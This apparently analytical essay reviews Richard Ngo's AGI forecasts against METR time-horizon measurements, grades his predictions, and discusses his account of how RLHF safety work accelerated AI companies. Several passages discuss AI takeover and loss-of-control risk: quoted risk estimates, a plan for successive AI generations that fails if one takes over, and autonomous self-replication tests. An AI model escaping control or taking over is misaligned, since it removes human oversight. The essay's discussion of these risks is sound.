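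Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. METR's measurements seem to confirm the one-hour forecast. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was up to 27 hours by November 2026.

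But neither number can be converted into the other. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive work and requires an AI to do better than most experts, whereas METR uses largely software tasks with checkable answers and requires success only half the time. An AI that completes half of the programming tasks that take an engineer 27 hours has a 27-hour time horizon, but if it does worse than most lawyers, teachers and managers on their one-hour tasks, it may not even be a one-hour AGI.

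The researcher Steven Byrnes raised a more basic objection under Ngo's post, that the length of a task may be a poor guide to its difficulty for an AI. Following the plot of an enormous book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month. Byrnes thought language models would soon be able to follow the plot, but might never invent the sensor without new algorithms. Ngo answered that an expert given a month would write a far better summary of the book than an AI's passable one. He conceded that his framework implies that AIs will become able to do different month-long tasks at closer times than people would otherwise expect. METR's newer results give Byrnes some support, since models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

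Growth rates make for a better comparison. In the same thread, Ngo guessed that *t* would increase tenfold every year and a half, which is a doubling time of

18 months ÷ log₂ 10 ≈ 5.4 months

Ngo called this a very rough figure that someone could persuade him to double or halve, which gives a range of about 2.7 to 10.8 months. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. Both figures fall within Ngo's range. They are also more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could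 shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Ngo's guess depends on its starting point. At his rate, getting from one second to an hour takes about 5.3 years, until 2028. Getting from one minute to an hour takes 2.7 years, until around the beginning of 2026, which is closer to what he wrote in the post. He started from one second and put coherent work over several days six or seven years away.

One reader instead expected growth to accelerate as AIs took over more of the research, and thought that by the end of 2027 AIs would be able to do nearly everything they still couldn't do at the end of 2025. The recent speed-up in METR's figures fits this forecast better than one with a constant growth rate, although the reader warned that the two forecasts would barely differ until it was almost too late.

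### The predictions for the end of 2025

The post also lists things that Ngo thought, with more than 50% probability, neural networks would or would not be able to do by the end of 2025. He expected most of them within about two years, but allowed 2.75 years because other people might apply stricter standards.

METR's results are relevant to several of these forecasts. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, when it was the leading model on METR's software tasks at the start of 2026. Newsroom America describes tests from November 2026 in which METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

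| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIs have human-level awareness of their own situation | Unclear | GPT-4 did well on simple questions about itself, but a quiz does not test how well a model understands the effects of its actions |
| They write better real-world plans than any one human, averaged over many fields | Unclear, leaning missed | METR's staff found no use for AI-designed evaluations almost a year later |
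| They outdo most peer reviewers | Unclear, leaning missed | Models were still worse than humans at judging philosophical arguments, though those are not scientific papers |
| They design, code and distribute whole apps, except the most complex | Unclear, leaning met | The best model managed about half of five-hour software tasks, but METR did not test distribution |
| They beat anyone at any computer task an office worker can do in ten minutes | Unclear | "Any task" is a very high bar, and software tests do not cover office work |
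| They write prize-winning stories and publishable 50,000-word books | Unclear | Prizes and publishers have very different standards |
| They make coherent five-minute films | Unclear | Ngo set no test of coherence |
| They pass the 2023 tests of autonomous replication, but cannot copy themselves out of secure servers | Unclear | A verdict needs a 2025 model's results on the 2023 tests |
| 5% of American adults report several romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot, and 1% a strong attachment | Unclear | A verdict needs a survey that asks both questions |
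| AIs cooperate on complex tasks without any training to do so | Unclear | Outsiders seldom know everything a model's training included |
| The best humans still write better novels | Unclear | Readers disagree about quality |
| The best humans are still better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days | Met | The best model failed about half of five-hour tasks, even in software |
| The best humans still make better scientific breakthroughs, though AIs have proved at least one new theorem | Unclear, leaning met | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came almost a year after the deadline |
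| Humans are still better at typical manual work | Unclear, leaning met | METR's tests cover only work at a computer, but robots had not matched people's range |

Only one of the fourteen forecasts has a firm verdict, which is too few to tell much about Ngo's skill as a forecaster. Firm verdicts on all fourteen would still be hard to score, because someone who gives each item a 55% chance should expect to miss about six. He seems to have done better on programming and been too optimistic about planning and reviewing, where success depends on judgement. If he did miss those two, his error was larger than the deadline implies, because he privately expected them sooner.

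### Takeoff and short timelines

After leaving OpenAI, Ngo recalled on the podcast Manifold that GPT-4 and the reasoning models that followed had led him to talk of things becoming "pretty crazy within a decade". By the time of the podcast, he thought robustness and autonomy were taking longer than people expected. An AI that runs a company, for example, has to act sensibly for months while clever people try to cheat it out of its money. He expected *t* to keep rising gradually over the next ten or fifteen years. He said greater scale might suddenly solve the problem, but he saw no particular reason to expect that from the next tenfold increase in computing power.

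If METR's 3.6-month doubling time held, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours in 22 months, by September 2028. Ngo's expectation of slower progress could still be right, but only if the gap between AI's success at checkable software tasks and its reliability in the rest of the economy became very large.

Ngo gave neither interviewer a median date or probability of his own when asked about AGI. The date he gave Filan was Cotra's. He also told Filan that half of his worry about existential risk was about alignment, a quarter about governance failures related to alignment, and a quarter about misuse or conflict, but he did not put a number on the total risk. On Manifold, he compared predicting when AGI would arrive to someone in 1500 trying to predict when the industrial revolution would happen without knowing what it would be. He preferred to ask how likely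 it was that the next few decades would bring less change than the last century, and he thought enormous change was much more likely.

In August 2026, in *What just happened?*, Ngo wrote that events had vindicated Christiano on two points, because takeoff had been much slower than Yudkowsky originally predicted and companies had come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He did not expect a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve AI software at a runaway pace without more hardware, and he advised alignment researchers to panic less about short timelines. In 2019 Jan Leike, a colleague at DeepMind, had argued for AGI in about six years. Ngo called such forecasts literally wrong but right in direction, because progress was faster than almost anyone thought.

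The prosaic AGI hypothesis has the stronger claim to being right. A slow approach to AGI is evidence against a sudden leap from weak systems, but it can't show how fast AIs will improve once they do most of the research. Christiano had argued that self-improvement would build up continuously, which is compatible with very fast progress at the end. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and calling for a pause.

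The forecasters of the AI Futures Project had also sharply shortened their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AIs. Before this update, even the author with the shortest timelines had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

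The forecasters' main new evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. The forecasters' own record is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

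Ngo published his advice more than two months before METR's assessment, so he did not have this evidence. A doubling of research speed is a serious reason to shorten timelines, but it is not yet a runaway process. In a runaway process, each round of improvement would speed up the next enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, even with a fixed supply of chips. Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about automated researchers in 2027, Ngo could still be right that hardware, or slow feedback from the real world, will limit what those researchers achieve. The central forecast by Lifland and colleagues will have failed if 2027 ends without AIs that can replace the best human researchers, and without a deliberate slowdown. Ngo gave no date by which the absence of a software-only singularity would prove him right.

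## AI companies, politics and Ngo's account of past mistakes

While Ngo worked at OpenAI, he wrote about power mostly in general terms. After he left, he began to name companies and colleagues. By 2026 he was arguing that people who had set out to make AI safe, including himself, had helped speed up its development and had been too afraid of powerful people to say so.

### A warning about backlash

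In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Ngo called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its members tend to do things that increase their power, such as raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, and favouring people who share their worries when awarding jobs and grants. He did not mean that they were selfish, and he accepted that nobody can get anything done without some power. But he thought they sought more power than most advocacy groups do, because they judge actions by their consequences, feel great urgency and often expect everyone else to act too late.

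Outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, so they often judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. Ngo considered this sensible, since people often invent good reasons for seeking power. He thought it helped explain hostile press coverage of AI safety and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He expected these struggles for power to get harder as more people came to see control over AI as worth fighting for. He advised informing the public, building safeguards against concentrated power, and caring more about whether decision-makers were competent than whether they already worried about AI. In a later addition, he warned that people who feel they must *ensure* a good outcome will try to control others, and that when this backfires, they become more worried and seek still more control.

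Some readers found it odd that an OpenAI employee had written this about safety advocates but said so little about OpenAI. Ngo said that AGI companies were strongly power-seeking, but he didn't discuss this further because he thought people already took it into account. He disclosed that he worked at OpenAI and said the company had not reviewed the post. He has since said that fear of OpenAI's executives governed many of his actions there, so his near-silence about the company in 2024 is poor evidence that he trusted it.

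Another reader later argued that the backlash was unavoidable because any issue that becomes prominent under the American voting system also becomes partisan. Advocates would therefore have to trade off public attention against polarisation, however politely they behaved. If so, Ngo's advice could still reduce the hostility that advocates bring on themselves, but it would not keep AI out of party politics.

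### Leaving OpenAI

In his resignation message of November 2024, Ngo wrote that it had become harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world. In April 2025 he and eleven other former employees filed a court brief opposing a restructuring that would have ended the OpenAI nonprofit's control over the business.

Ngo has since told readers not to give him much credit for leaving OpenAI. He wrote in 2026 that the main catalyst was the break-up of the team led by Miles Brundage, with whom he had worked. He could have stayed, but with much less research freedom. He thought he deserved more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020, when he had less money and prestige. This account is compatible with his resignation message, but the message alone makes his departure look more like a protest than it was.

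In a talk he published in March 2025, Ngo divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. He argued that the third, which had to work on a much larger scale, would need political understanding and virtue. Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, objected that virtue does not determine what people should do. The objection is fair, since two honest people can disagree about whether to join an AI company, and Ngo did not offer specific rules until 2026.

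### Right-wing ideas and censorship

In July 2025 Ngo wrote that he increasingly found right-wing political ideas useful for thinking about AGI. *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics* (2025) begins with a claim by the philosopher Nathan Cofnas that left-wing egalitarianism dominates intellectual life only because differences in cognitive ability between human groups are taboo. Ngo agreed, and added that existing differences are small compared with those he expected in an age of AGI. His point about AGI doesn't depend on Cofnas's claim, because a person can expect AIs to be far more intelligent than humans without having any view on differences between human groups.

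One reader replied that advanced AI will require redistribution within and between countries, which right-wing parties usually oppose. Another preferred classical liberalism, arguing that every rival on the left or right relies on coercion and will lose legitimacy as the stakes rise.

Ngo's *Elite coordination via the consensus of power* (2025) is about how elites coordinate. A critic responded by discussing the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who calls the consensus of academia and the press "the Cathedral". The critic thought Yarvin mainly disliked which ideas had won. The critic argued that members of a dominant class seldom notice their dominance, and start to find the consensus oppressive once their own views fall outside it.

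Ngo made his fullest claims about censorship in *What just happened?*. He argued that AI companies had copied social media firms, even setting up "Trust and Safety" teams, and had, in the name of safety, trained their models to avoid certain political views. An early Anthropic paper listed six kinds of harmful output. Ngo classed three as ideological, including offensive text and social bias, and two as common pretexts for censorship. Only leaking personal information seemed clearly non-partisan to him.

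These classifications are Ngo's own. He also gives a less political motive for OpenAI's early content rules, which were partly a response to users who were getting GPT-2 to write sexual material about children. In a footnote, he quotes a writer who attributes the usual outlook of language models to the recent internet text they learn from, which moderation has already filtered. If so, a model could have a political slant that its developer never chose.

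In 2026 the research organisation Resolution offered Ngo a job and then withdrew the offer. By his account, its leaders feared that his political statements would make it harder to recruit other researchers. The immediate cause was a politics curriculum he had written, which covered racial IQ differences and what he called anti-white racism alongside less right-wing topics. Ngo replied that intellectual taboos do more harm than people expect. He thought that if AI governance groups had spoken more freely, they would have been less likely to side with the Democrats and alienate Donald Trump's supporters.

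One critic objected to Ngo's attitudes rather than his beliefs, citing his reposting of an account that campaigns for deportations. Another reader considered some of that account's posts bigoted. Ngo said he would not have reposted the examples they showed him, but he declined to call them reprehensible because he thought people were using liberal norms to move society towards an illiberal left. He admitted he had said too little about Trump's bad behaviour and said he intended to correct this.

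Ngo's worry about concentrated power is not partisan. He has no firm position on banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but he thinks a ban would reduce the danger from terrorists and increase the danger from governments and companies. He generally worries more about the danger from governments and companies.

### How safety research fed into ChatGPT

Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean the tendency of people or movements to produce the opposite of their stated goals. Alignment researchers had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and he argues that they mostly did the reverse. He blames this on "pragmatic alignment", a culture in which people justified work at AI companies by its expected effects and almost never challenged anyone who misused such arguments. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to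 produce outputs that people rate highly.

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led alignment research and did foundational work on RLHF, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He worked on RLHF for a safety reason. People will eventually have to supervise AIs whose work they cannot judge unaided, and Christiano hoped to solve this by combining many AIs that imitate humans into a more capable system that would still be safe. He and others defended RLHF as a first step towards such methods, but Ngo says the next step more or less never came.

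OpenAI's researchers moved from simple simulated tasks to language models, and then to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Meanwhile, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed to make the models larger, partly by arguing that alignment research needed a model able to discuss human values. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

By 2021 another OpenAI team was building WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo remembers its leading researcher, John Schulman, presenting it as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code, as well as its question-and-answer format and RLHF training. A member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch in 2022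 brought many billions of dollars into AI.

Christiano has since argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF, if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo replied that in OpenAI's own tests, raters preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. This counts against Christiano only if the larger model had already been trained on example answers, which Ngo thought a chart in the InstructGPT paper showed. Beth Barnes suggested that the small model had an unfair advantage because it had been trained on the raters' preferences, but Ngo did not think this changed much. He also mentioned Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged outputs".

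This is good evidence that RLHF made chatbots more pleasant to use, but weaker evidence about the effect of ChatGPT's launch, because nobody knows how many people would have used a somewhat worse version or how soon another company would have released a better chatbot.

Christiano's other defence was that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. This argument relies on an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that builds up while nobody is using them. Ngo objected that work done earlier normally lets people do more later. An overhang argument works only if something else limits progress once the easy improvements are gone. But safety advocates had used such arguments to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, so little except the supply of chips was left to limit progress.

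By 2026 several of them, including Christiano, were taking seriously the idea of a software-only singularity, which a shortage of chips would not prevent. Ngo doubts this idea, but he argued that if they are right, the earlier work simply brought the singularity closer. He accuses them of having an inconsistent worldview. That is fair to anyone who still defends both positions, but a researcher could honestly have expected in 2021 that chips would be the limit and changed their mind since.

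Ngo found the same pattern elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model project and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose language assistant as a way to study alignment, so the company's researchers were building the kind of system they proposed to align.

Funders made a related mistake, which Ngo calls "jumping down the slippery slope": they treated an outcome as inevitable and then contributed heavily to it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, about 3% of the billion dollars that donors had pledged. Donors reportedly paid only $133 million in the end, so the grant came to

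30 ÷ 133 ≈ 23%

of OpenAI's charitable funding. People who thought they were making a marginal contribution had become one of its main donors.

Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He argues instead that nobody should entrust great power to people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend, or trust a community that doesn't hold them accountable. He therefore needs to show that the researchers misjudged or misrepresented their own work. The history of RLHF makes misjudgement plausible, but we cannot tell from it which researchers were insincere.

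### Ngo's own part in it

Ngo now says that closeness to money, prestige and power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Once there, he was too ready to believe its chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2022 or 2023, Altman told him that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer by using up an overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make far more computing power available. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman's plan contradicts his argument, but it does not prove what he believed when he spoke to Ngo.

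Ngo also reread an old post by Adam Shimi, part of a small early debate about whether the alignment community should criticise AGI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he had been afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he was horrified by how sycophantic he had been. In a separate exchange, Ngo told an earlier critic, "you were significantly closer to the correct position than I was." He added that they both should have asked whether there was any clear line between alignment and capabilities research.

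The vote is on record, but Ngo reconstructed the motive years later. Much of the history also relies on his memory of conversations, and he did not show the sequence to most of the people in it before posting. He has withdrawn a claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with scale. His retrospective may also reflect the motivated reasoning he warned about in 2019, because the only field he considers reliably good to promote is his own, agent foundations. He acknowledges that readers could see this as "talking my book".

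### The rules he proposes

Ngo has given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry, though he still thinks alignment is a real problem. He wants people to pursue deep scientific understanding and to judge one another by their integrity. He suggests treating claims to be helping at the margin like a promise to ride a stock-market bubble and sell just before it bursts. The plan could work, but other people are making similar plans, and each of them makes the bubble bigger.

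He also asks people to choose as though they were deciding for a much wider group. A researcher tempted to join an unethical company to reduce its harm should ask what would happen if everyone with similar reasons did the same. For more complicated decisions, people should say publicly which beliefs their choice depends on, and admit when those beliefs turn out wrong or their reasons change. For example, if Amodei had said publicly that he intended not to advance capabilities, Anthropic's employees could have held him to it. Finally, he says people must sometimes give up money, prestige or power. Ngo praises MIRI for keeping its research private by default when it feared that publishing would advance capabilities.

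*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to the sequence, quotes four current strategies that Ngo thinks repeat old mistakes: persuading the US government to take AGI much more seriously, building automated alignment researchers, trusting Anthropic too much, and trading clear thinking about politics for conformity. Building automated alignment researchers is the easiest to connect to the history of RLHF, since an AI that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too.

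His rules are more specific than his earlier appeal to virtue, but they still leave room for rationalisation. One reader pointed out that people can choose whichever principles suit them, just as they can choose convenient predictions. Another replied that a community's rules are harder to change once its members have adopted them, whereas evidence about consequences changes all the time, and people can use it as a respectable excuse to change course. That is a good argument for public commitments if people make them before they know which choice will benefit them.

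### Objections to the retrospective

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, thought Ngo had been too kind to MIRI. MIRI had planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher, so more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 might have funded an attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited its statements from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former employee's account of a recruitment drive. Ngo also argued that the plan would fail gracefully, because MIRI would not build anything until it understood agency. This is a sound reason to prefer MIRI's mistake to OpenAI's, but it doesn't make MIRI's strategy good. Dai's example shows that intelligent people can make huge strategic errors even when no large company is corrupting them.

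Another reader suggested that capabilities had advanced faster than alignment because they were easier to advance, and that warning people about AGI was bound to make some of them race to build it. If so, there may have been no better option. This could explain much of the outcome, but not the researchers' silence about their employers. It also implies that they should have abandoned their original plan once they saw how hard it was to advance one kind of research without the other.

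Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, raised the problem of incentives. In early 2023 his group noticed several easy ways to make language models more capable and chose not to write about them. Groups get little credit for research they decide not to do, and for years his had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit added that people listen to Ngo partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that someone with better judgement might have refused those jobs and gone unheard.

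Ngo agreed that his position should make people more sceptical of him and his advice. He thought that small groups that reward restraint would do better in the long run, and said he was writing for people who were already nearly able to live this way. His reply answers the objection for a few people, many of them with savings, but does not show how a large field could follow the same rules.

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team disagreed with Ngo about how science progresses, arguing that researchers make less progress if they restrict which questions they may ask. Ngo replied that he wanted more curiosity, not a stricter definition of alignment. They also disagreed about a plan to build successive generations of AI, which depends on no generation taking over. Ngo objected that developers have no reliable measure of how close an AI is to taking over, so the plan will appear to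 work until it fails.

### Christiano returns to OpenAI

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety and security committee. In response, Ngo gave up his membership of Constellation, an office shared by several AI safety organisations. He considered Christiano the biggest influence on strategy there. Ngo wrote that Christiano had not publicly criticised OpenAI while working at the company, and predicted that the appointment would mainly help it deflect criticism.

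Ngo overstated his case when he complained that Christiano expressed "only excitement" about OpenAI itself. Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. But Ngo's worry about silence had some basis. When a reader asked, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021, a fact he had never mentioned publicly.

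One commenter defended a division of labour in which some thoughtful people give up their public voice to gain influence inside powerful institutions, while others stay independent. Ngo's account of his time at OpenAI is a reason to doubt that insiders keep their judgement. But Christiano has a formal power that Ngo lacked as an employee, because the committee can halt the release of a model. If it does so against the wishes of OpenAI's executives, that will be evidence against Ngo's prediction.
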